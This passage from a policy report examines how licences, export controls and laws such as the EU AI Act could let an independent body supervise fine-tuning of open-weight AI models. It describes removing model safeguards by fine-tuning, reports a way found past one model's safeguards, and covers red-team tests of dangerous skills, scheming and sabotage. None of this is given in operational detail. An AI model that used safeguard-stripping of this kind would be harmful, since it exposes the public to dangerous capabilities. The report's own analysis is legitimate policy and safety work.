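SFC has won some of the preliminary rulings. In December 2023 the California court rejected Vizio's argument that federal copyright law displaced the contract claim, as DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports. Two years later the judge ruled for Vizio on a narrower point, that the GPL does not oblige it to let owners reinstall modified software. In February 2026 the judge considered whether an outsider can enforce the licence. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) reports that the judge found the question unsettled, partly because the two sides dispute what the licence was intended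 to do, and sent it to trial. PPC Land's *Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad industry* (2026) gave the starting date as 10 August 2026.

A model licence could avoid much of this argument by naming the supervisor as a body entitled to enforce it, which the GPL does not do. The delay would be harder to avoid. SFC sued in October 2021 and was ready for trial in January 2026, but an older case then took priority, as Kühn (2026) explains in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*. If a ruling on a model took nearly five years, hardly anyone would still be using the model by then.

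The open-source lawyer Luis Villa (2024), in *Vizio lawsuit part 2*, warned that the December 2023 ruling could turn out to be a Pyrrhic victory for the GPL. Companies may avoid a licence that any customer can enforce, and fine-tuners could likewise avoid a model that is subject to outside inspection.

### Inspectors with a contract

Sellers of business software have gone further than the GPL by writing inspection into their contracts. Oracle's standard terms let it audit a customer's use of its programs after 45 days' written notice. The auditors count installations, users and processors, compare the totals with what the customer bought, and bill for the difference. The food company Mars sued Oracle in 2015 over how much an audit could cover, and the two resolved the dispute out of court.

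The nearest precedent for an outside licence inspector is the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group that Microsoft and other software companies set up in 1988. It acts for many vendors. It has invited employees to report employers who use unlicensed copies, and in the United States has offered rewards of up to $1 million. After a tip, it typically writes to the company and asks it to audit its own computers and produce proof of purchase for every copy. Most cases end in a settlement: the company pays a penalty, deletes the unlicensed copies and buys the licences it needs. The BSA has used the settlement money to pay for more enforcement.

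The BSA is independent of the software's users but not of its makers, who fund it and give it its authority. A similar body for open-weight models would work for the original developers and might not pursue a fine-tuner whose conduct embarrassed one of them.

A bigger difference is that a vendor of office software loses a sale when someone uses an unlicensed copy, so it has a reason to pay for inspections and a sum to demand afterwards. The developer of a free model loses no sale when someone strips the model's safeguards. Most of the harm falls on other people, who aren't parties to the licence and may never learn which model was involved.

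Software auditors also have an easier task, which is to compare the number of copies with the number of receipts. An inspector of fine-tuning would have to judge whether a set of training examples was likely to make a model dangerous, and researchers with full access to the data still get this wrong. The BSA's best source of information is disgruntled employees, and a fine-tuner who works alone has no employees to report them.

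Inspection clauses would therefore work best where fine-tuners already have a contract and a reputation to protect. Customers of a hosted service accept the host's terms before uploading anything, so the host could add a clause letting an outside supervisor inspect their fine-tuning, without relying on copyright in the weights. A compute provider could do the same for companies that fine-tune on rented machines, although many of them would prefer a provider that didn't require inspection.

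A drug company might accept inspection of fine-tuning on its own hardware in return for a model it could not get on easier terms. A person who wants a model without safeguards would download one whose licence does not require inspection, or ignore the requirement. A company in a country that does not cooperate might comply if it sold products elsewhere, because a court there could block the sales. If the company sold only at home, the developer would have to rely on the local courts. A private licence also lacks the criminal penalties that can back a government's export licence.

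## Export control as authority and precedent

People who break a government's export rules can go to prison, whereas breaking a developer's licence usually risks only a lawsuit. The United States also sends officials to visit foreign buyers after a sale and check how they use what they bought, much as an independent supervisor of fine-tuning would. However, American export rules exempt most things their owners have already published, including open-weight models.

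### Duties that follow an item abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Under its Export Administration Regulations, an exporter may need a licence because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or how they will use it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive items with a code for each type, and the code determines which destinations require a licence. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that suppliers need a licence to serve. BIS added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Separate rules cover exports for certain uses, such as some countries' military intelligence. BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now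 needs a licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says that BIS increasingly uses these "is informed" letters, and has sent them to Nvidia about products for China.

These duties continue after the item leaves the country. A buyer may need a new licence to send it to a third country or to another company in the same country. Some rules also cover foreign products made with American technology. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software for Huawei (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Two German subsidiaries had made them in plants that relied on equipment derived from American technology. A supervisor would like a similar duty to apply to every derivative of a model, because terms in private licences tend to disappear after a few successive derivatives.

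### Why published weights fall outside

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts software or technology from the export regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Meta therefore doesn't need an export licence to put Llama on Hugging Face, and a customer in Shenzhen doesn't need one to download it. A supervisor who relied on export law would have no authority over what that customer then does with the model.

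The exemption does not cover unpublished derivatives. If an American company fine-tunes Llama and sends the unpublished result to China, the export rules can apply to the new weights. But BIS currently enforces no list entry for weights, so the company would probably need a licence only if the recipient or the use was restricted. The company could avoid even that requirement by publishing the weights for everyone, so the exemption does not suit a supervisor worried about misuse.

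Under this wording, BIS could also say that a model isn't "published" if its developer requires fine-tuners to register and accept inspection, because those requirements arguably restrict further dissemination. Export law would then back the supervisor's licence, but developers would have another reason to choose a permissive licence instead.

Commerce can change the exemption, and has done so for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun, which remain under control even after publication. It could add model weights, subject to the constitutional limits discussed below. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every customer, and would do little about misuse in the United States. A new rule also couldn't recall copies already abroad or stop a Chinese developer from publishing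 its own model.

### Visiting the buyer

BIS calls its visits end-use checks. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions and notifies the foreign government or company. An officer then visits the buyer, looks for the goods, asks how the buyer uses them, and recommends a rating. The rating is "favorable" if the buyer is following the rules, "unfavorable" if there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access. A buyer with a bad rating should go on a watch list, which makes future purchases harder.

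In the 2025 fiscal year BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. Many governments therefore already tolerate foreign inspectors on their companies' premises, presumably because the companies want to keep buying American products.

China receives few visits for the size of its trade. The table uses figures from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), and its last column is calculated from them.

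| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks after shipment | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

The totals presumably include many ordinary goods, so BIS probably checks a larger share of sensitive ones. But the auditors also found that BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them. Of the other 76, half had been open for more than a year, and in 13 cases staff had not put buyers with bad results on the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

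An earlier report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), covers 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Officers rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable because they found signs of a violation, and 94 unverified because they failed to complete the check. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use the official criteria for choosing targets. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. BIS had opened 290 cases involving the two countries and closed only seven, since a case generally takes four to five years.

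The State Department runs a similar programme for weapons, Blue Lantern. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in the 2024 fiscal year were unfavourable, and that the share fell below a third the next year. The results of these programmes show that visits can find violations when officials choose the right transactions to check. They don't show how often the average buyer cheats, because the programmes look for suspicious transactions.

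Inspection visits work for machines because a machine can be in only one place. An officer who finds a server in the agreed building, with the right serial number, knows that it isn't in a military laboratory. Finding the model's weights on that server doesn't rule out copies elsewhere, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The buyer could show the officer the approved weights, a matching hash and a clean access log while a second copy runs in another city.

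An officer could still test the model on the declared server, or check that nobody had opened the case of a chip holding a locked model's keys. But this would require different staff. BIS had 585 funded positions in the 2024 fiscal year and no long-term workforce plan, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. It has asked for another $215 million for the 2027 fiscal year, and Miller & Chevalier say this would more than double its enforcement team and add specialised engineers. Even then, visits would work much better for a few hundred companies that hold valuable models than for the thousands of people who publish derivatives.

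### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to a standing system of control over model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added a code, 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule required a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, with some exceptions.

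The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export controlled weights to the third tier, which included China. Elsewhere abroad, only companies with headquarters in the first tier could store the weights, in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff. The rule therefore let BIS regulate where a model was kept and who kept it after it had left the country, but not what was done with it.

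The rule counted fine-tuning and other later training toward its threshold of operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* notes, so a developer couldn't stay below the threshold by leaving some training until after the model was finished. The control could also apply to weights made abroad with advanced chips covered by American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* includes weights "further trained or modified" after the original training. A foreign company that fine-tuned a controlled model on such chips could therefore need American permission to send the result to another country.

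The rule exempted published weights, however large the model. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it also did not control closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models below that figure would have become exempt too. Exporters could make the comparison themselves, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or they could ask BIS to decide. Supervision of fine-tuning could be divided similarly, with technical bodies judging models and BIS issuing the licences.

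The exemption did not automatically extend to closed models derived from open-weight ones, as Perkins Coie warned clients. The usual summary of the test is that such a model could come under control if the further training exceeded 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training. Since the code covered only models above 10²⁶ operations, 10% of the training was also at least 10²⁵. For a model with 70 billion weights, a fine-tuner would reach that figure after

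$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times (7 \times 10^{10})} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens}$$

or about 24 trillion fragments of text. Meta trained the original Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. The test would have caught a company that used a published model as the starting point for a much stronger private one. It would not have caught anyone who removed safeguards, because that takes millions of times less computing.

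None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS had not formally removed it by mid-2026, although the agency planned to do so by the end of September. One of its provisions, *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, was still in the eCFR in August.

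### The order to Anthropic

A year after abandoning the rule, the same administration applied export controls to two closed models, Anthropic's newest, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter about them on 12 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the first American export control applied to a model instead of to chips. The code 4E091 came earlier but was not enforced.

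*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon had told officials that a researcher had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. According to an article in Lawfare, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

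Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes a letter in which security experts opposed the order, arguing that it took a good tool from defenders while models with similar abilities, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, remained available. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that anyone could download it.

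The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that listed trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the remaining controls ended nearly three weeks after the original letter, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. A government agency had therefore got a developer to change a model's safeguards after release, which no independent supervisor has done. It could do so because Anthropic still held the weights and could switch the models off.

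The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries but applied to all foreigners. Giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But the rules require a "release" of the technology, and a person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. In 2016 BIS said that merely having potential access was not a release. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy on a model's answers, a method called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the version that a computer runs as an export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the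 government lifted the controls about a week later.

How much a supervisor could require during fine-tuning would depend on whether export controls cover access to a model or only its release. If access is an export, a host could need a licence before a foreign customer trained anything, and BIS could make an outside audit a condition of that licence. If only a release counts, the host could let foreign customers train without a licence and would need one only to hand over the weights. The second interpretation has a stronger legal basis because, according to the essay, access to the weights themselves is probably a release. Neither interpretation would cover an American customer working in the United States.

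### The encryption precedent

Encryption software is the closest earlier case of a government trying to control exports of something that anyone can copy. For most of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, and its makers needed a licence to export it. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most of it from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's list, but without the usual exemption for published material. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still excluded this software from its guidance on publication. Posting encryption code online could therefore count as an illegal export, and a government would need the same rule to control exports of open weights.

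The controls hampered companies, which sold weaker products abroad, but they didn't keep strong encryption in the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared overseas. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. Later, PGP's supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. A model with a trillion weights would be much harder to print, but a single upload would be enough to get it out of the country.

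Daniel Bernstein brought the best-known legal challenge. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The government said he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 in his favour in 1999. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because cryptographers use it to express ideas to each other. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. Such schemes need strong safeguards, but this one gave officials wide discretion without a firm deadline or proper court review.

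The case did not settle that all code is speech, though people sometimes cite it as if it had. The panel limited its ruling to source code, and the court set the panel's opinion aside when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Another rule that October, in the Federal Register (2000), ended a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

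The remaining encryption controls might suit a supervisor better than the original ones. Today anyone may publish encryption source code, but in some cases they must email its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency. A similar rule for derivative models would give a supervisor a list of published models and a contact for each, without requiring permission to publish. The list would presumably omit models from people who strip safeguards under a false name, because they would not send the email.

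### Whether weights are speech

Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. A programmer can read Snuffle and learn how it works, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Weights look more like the compiled version of a program, which the *Bernstein* panel did not rule on. However, researchers study weights and publish them to share their results, and a model's output can be speech even if its weights aren't.

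Mark and Scher (2025), who work at organisations concerned with AI risk, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still classify government limits on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is sensible advice for a supervisor too, because without those protections a court could strike down the whole system years after it began.

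Under the older censorship cases, those protections would include clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. A supervisor would then find it hard to delay a derivative's release for months of testing. A supervisor that inspected private fine-tuning without controlling publication would have less trouble with prior restraint, though it would need a legal right to enter and search.

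### Washington and Beijing

American policy on open weights has changed quickly. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, suggested that the United States should export open-weight models rather than restrict them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In July 2026 Kratsios accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table", as Uren reports. According to a September article in Lawfare, sanctions were still on the table, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

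Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software, but would not stop it from publishing weights or Americans from downloading them. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was put on the list by the Biden administration in January 2025 and has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Financial sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with Moonshot, and might lead Hugging Face to remove Moonshot's models, but copies would remain available elsewhere.

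American developers face a separate proposal. In June President Trump ordered a system of voluntary government reviews for advanced models before release. Officials told AI companies in August that they were considering adding open-weight models, which were exempt at the time, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). A review before release could stop a dangerous model from becoming public, but reviewers would learn little about what fine-tuners might do afterwards unless they fine-tuned the model themselves to see how easily its safeguards could be removed.

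The Chinese government may be a more important regulator of open weights than the American one, since most of the leading open models are Chinese. Uren described emerging reports in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models, and expected the government to become less comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Moonshot, the leading developer, nevertheless published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. If Beijing imposes restrictions, the supply of new open models could shrink much faster than under any American rule, though older models would still be available for fine-tuning.

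Governments also use export rules as leverage in negotiations, which is a problem for a supervisor that needs steady authority. Miller & Chevalier note that the United States has increasingly used them for foreign policy instead of national security. In late 2025, during trade talks with China, BIS suspended a rule for a year that had extended its restrictions to companies owned by those on its restricted lists. An inspection system based on export law could likewise lose its powers for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

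### Chokepoints and the four fine-tuners

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that many people must pass through and few organisations control. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, lists chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory, and knowledge of how to build models. The Diffusion Rule and the order to Anthropic suggest two more: closed weights before they leave the developer, and access to hosted models.

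The argument is strongest for building new frontier models, which takes thousands of advanced chips. Fine-tuning starts with a model somebody else has already built. A related objection in Just Security is that controls can gain time but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when open releases and fine-tuning communities exist on every continent. This doesn't refute Khawam, because a delay can be useful. If chip controls held back the next Chinese open-weight model by six months, defenders would have six more months before anyone could remove its safeguards.

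An export licence could give a supervisor real power over hosted fine-tuning for foreign customers. BIS could let a host train models for them on condition that an outside auditor saw the data and tested each model before the host sent out the weights. The host is easy to find and would risk its business by breaking the condition. It would not need a licence to serve American customers, so a separate domestic law would have to cover them.

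Export control would give the government little authority over fine-tuners who rent cloud machines unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security could then require checks on foreign companies that rent enough memory to fine-tune a very large model, but there would still be too many small jobs to review.

Export controls would apply to fine-tuners with their own hardware only if they were abroad and bought controlled chips. BIS could then make visits a condition of the sale, and an officer could confirm that a foreign drug company's servers were where the company said they were. A visit would be less useful for finding an undeclared fine-tuning run. BIS also couldn't require visits to someone with an ordinary graphics card or to an American who bought chips in the United States.

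If the fine-tuner's government does not cooperate, export control can only limit supplies, and smuggling weakens that limit. In a criminal case described in BIS's annual report, prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. Controls probably still make it slower and more expensive to fine-tune the largest models there, but they make little difference to someone who only wants to remove a small model's safeguards.

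## Legal duties on fine-tuners and on original developers

Export controls apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. An ordinary law could put duties on anyone who fine-tunes a model, or on the developer who published it, and could let an independent supervisor check that they comply. So far governments have put most of these duties on original developers and few on fine-tuners.

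### Three places to put the duty

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three options. A government can regulate fine-tuners directly, require original developers to guard against what fine-tuners might do, or add no new regulation and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

Regulating fine-tuners directly would let a regulator act against the person who made a dangerous change. Honest fine-tuners would also know their legal duties, and even a light duty such as registration would let the regulator see who is fine-tuning which models. The main objection is that fine-tuners are numerous and varied, from individuals to multinationals. Compliance would cost small firms the most, and many people might ignore rules they didn't expect anyone to enforce. Some fine-tuners also weaken safeguards without knowing it, or know too little about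 the base model to test for this.

Original developers are far fewer than fine-tuners and have more money, and many already take some precautions. But if the law covered only them, a regulator could do nothing about a fine-tuner who made a model dangerous. Developers might also protect themselves by banning fine-tuning or watching customers too closely. Williams and colleagues add that many possible duties, such as monitoring fine-tuning and vetting customers, would be impractical for open models. That mostly leaves testing before release and deciding whether to release at all.

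Liability law covers harms that nobody foresaw, and it costs nothing to people who cause no harm. However, a victim would have to prove that a fine-tuner was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, usually without access to the model. If the fine-tuner was anonymous, the victim would have nobody to sue. Guidance is quick to write, but people can ignore it.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now. They also recommend that any government that regulates original developers require them to consider later modification of their models. They would regulate fine-tuners only if serious risks remained, and only those who modified a model that the law already covered. Such a fine-tuner would have to register if they had knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had other reasons to think the risk might have become unacceptable. They would then have to show either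 that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

This test would cover someone who removed safeguards by fine-tuning on ten examples, even though a compute threshold would miss them. But criminals wouldn't register, and the regulator would still have to find out about the fine-tuning run and prove what the fine-tuner knew.

### The European one-third test

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts duties on "providers" of general-purpose models, meaning those who develop such a model and place it on the EU market. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify when fine-tuning creates a new model with a new provider. The European Commission (2025) gave its answer in guidelines that July. A fine-tuner becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is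 the large-scale danger that comes with the most capable models. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses the computing power spent on the modification:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

Meta trained the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. A fine-tuner would become a provider at a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 5 trillion tokens if it retrained all the weights. This would take one H100 processor roughly 166 years. The three-hour job on 10 million tokens described earlier is 500,000 times too small to reach that threshold, and removing the safeguards with ten examples is about 200 million times too small.

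The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The Commission expects few current modifications to meet the threshold for this, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". A few derivatives are large enough, such as the Llama 2 model that Zhu and colleagues tested, which had 750 billion tokens of extra training.

If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold drops to a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Had Meta kept its figures secret, the second threshold would apply to the Llama model, which works out to about 79 billion tokens. A developer's secrecy can therefore bring more fine-tuners of its models under the law, though most use far fewer tokens than that.

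The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat models of all sizes equally, since the same fine-tuning data takes more computing on a larger model. But equal treatment doesn't make computing a good measure of danger. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use tools. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The law firm blog Technology’s Legal Edge likewise describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly changed what a model could do, even with fairly small datasets.

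Most fine-tuners can reasonably assume that the duties don't apply to them, because the FAQ ties provider status specifically to the one-third figure. The Commission's wording leaves some room for a stricter reading, since that figure is only indicative. Someone who strips the safeguards from one of the most capable open models has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly, however little computing it took. The guidelines also don't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

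Fine-tuners who do qualify must document their modification and the new training data, but not the whole model. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too. The fine-tuner must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against attacks and report serious incidents. For models without systemic risk, publishing the weights under a free and open-source licence removes the duty to keep technical documentation.

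This exemption could discourage developers from requiring supervision in their licences. To qualify, a licence must let anyone modify the model without payment "or other restrictions". The Commission allows identity checks and narrow, safety-based limits on use, but a developer might lose the exemption if its licence made fine-tuners accept inspections.

### Fine-tuners outside the EU

The Act covers providers who place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps this rule. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine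 a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, the AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Office has most of the powers that an independent supervisor would want, but it can use them only against providers, and few fine-tuners are providers. A fine-tuner who does count as a provider could still ignore a fine if they had no money or customers in Europe. The Act also covers supplying a model only as part of "a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, which may exclude a hobbyist who uploads one for fun.

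The 2026 amendments strengthened the Office's powers mainly over AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, rather than over the models inside them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone supervises most systems built on a model developed by the same company or corporate group. It can enter the company's premises, copy records, bring in outside auditors, and recover its costs from companies that broke the rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the existing duties for general-purpose models did not change.

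A company that lightly fine-tunes Llama and builds a medical assistant on it usually stays under national supervision, because Meta developed the model. The new inspection power also covers only premises in the EU, so the amendments changed almost nothing for a fine-tuner in Singapore or São Paulo.

### Rules that depend on purpose

The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made to produce child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence applies regardless of the amount of computing used, so someone who trains an adapter in 15 minutes at home commits the same offence as someone who rents a data centre. Because the offence includes possession, police who find such a tool during a lawful search of a computer can act even if the owner never published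 it.

The offence made it difficult to test models, because checking whether a model can produce abuse images may mean producing some. In November 2025 the government proposed a power to authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to run such tests. An independent supervisor would need the same permission.

In July 2026 the EU added two purpose-based bans to the AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the bans apply to systems designed for these purposes and to systems whose makers failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable misuse. The second category could include an original developer, but only if the misuse is possible "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't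 settle whether training an adapter is a significant modification. A developer could argue that it is, while a regulator could reply that it takes 20 photographs and a home computer.

The EU ban is also weaker against individuals, because the Act's rules for users exclude personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes such images of a neighbour at home would be subject to criminal law instead. An adapter published on its own may not count as an AI system, because it does nothing without a base model.

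Lawmakers can define these offences by purpose because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to build such a tool. But a model with cyberattack skills can have legitimate uses. A security company may fine-tune one to find and repair software flaws, and a thief could use the same model to break in. Whether someone had broken a ban on fine-tuning for attack would depend on their intentions, which the training data often doesn't reveal. The ban might still be useful against someone who advertises a model for crime.

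### China and the United States

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, drawn up under the country's internet regulator, is guidance and doesn't create enforceable duties. The second version, from 2025, warned that flaws in an open base model spread to the models people build on it, and that open release makes it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Version 3.0, from September 2026, also addresses open-source communities, which is a sensible place to intervene because a few communities distribute the work of many fine-tuners.

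China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that these rules apply to both open and closed models and focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a company that fine-tunes a model for internal use or a developer that serves only users outside China.

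American law on advanced models hardly covers fine-tuners. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards this total, but the developer must have used that much computing itself, so the law does not cover someone who downloads a huge model and trains it a little. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also targets large developers. Some state laws on particular uses, such as hiring, can apply to a company that modifies an AI system, but they deal with discrimination, not safeguards.

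California came closer to regulating fine-tuners with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million would have created a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer. Below that level, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause catastrophes. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits. It therefore combined the first two options that Williams and colleagues describe, but its threshold for fine-tuners was about as hard to reach as the European one.

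The US federal government has only a voluntary review of advanced models before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote in August that the review apparently left out open-weight models. He wants Congress to make it compulsory for open and closed models and to ban any model that fails. He rejects the objection that reviewing open models is pointless because people can remove their safeguards, arguing that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too. But the developer of a closed model can stop offering fine-tuning, which weakens his reply. A better reply is that reviewers could remove the safeguards themselves and assess the model without them.

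### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes this "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, it trained the model on exercises in breaking into practice systems.

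The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have been slightly better at biology, but it didn't advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI had outside experts review the method, but it carried out the attack itself and decided what result would be acceptable.

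Thinking Machines involved outsiders more directly by giving four organisations early access when it tested Inkling, the model it released in July 2026, along with a smaller version. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyberattack skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None of them found capabilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models, or meaningfully weaker safeguards.

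Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its tests of dangerous skills. The altered models gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open models. Judging by Thinking Machines' description, this attack was milder than OpenAI's because it only trained the models to stop refusing, which reveals what they already know. OpenAI also tried to teach its model new skills, as a well-funded attacker would.

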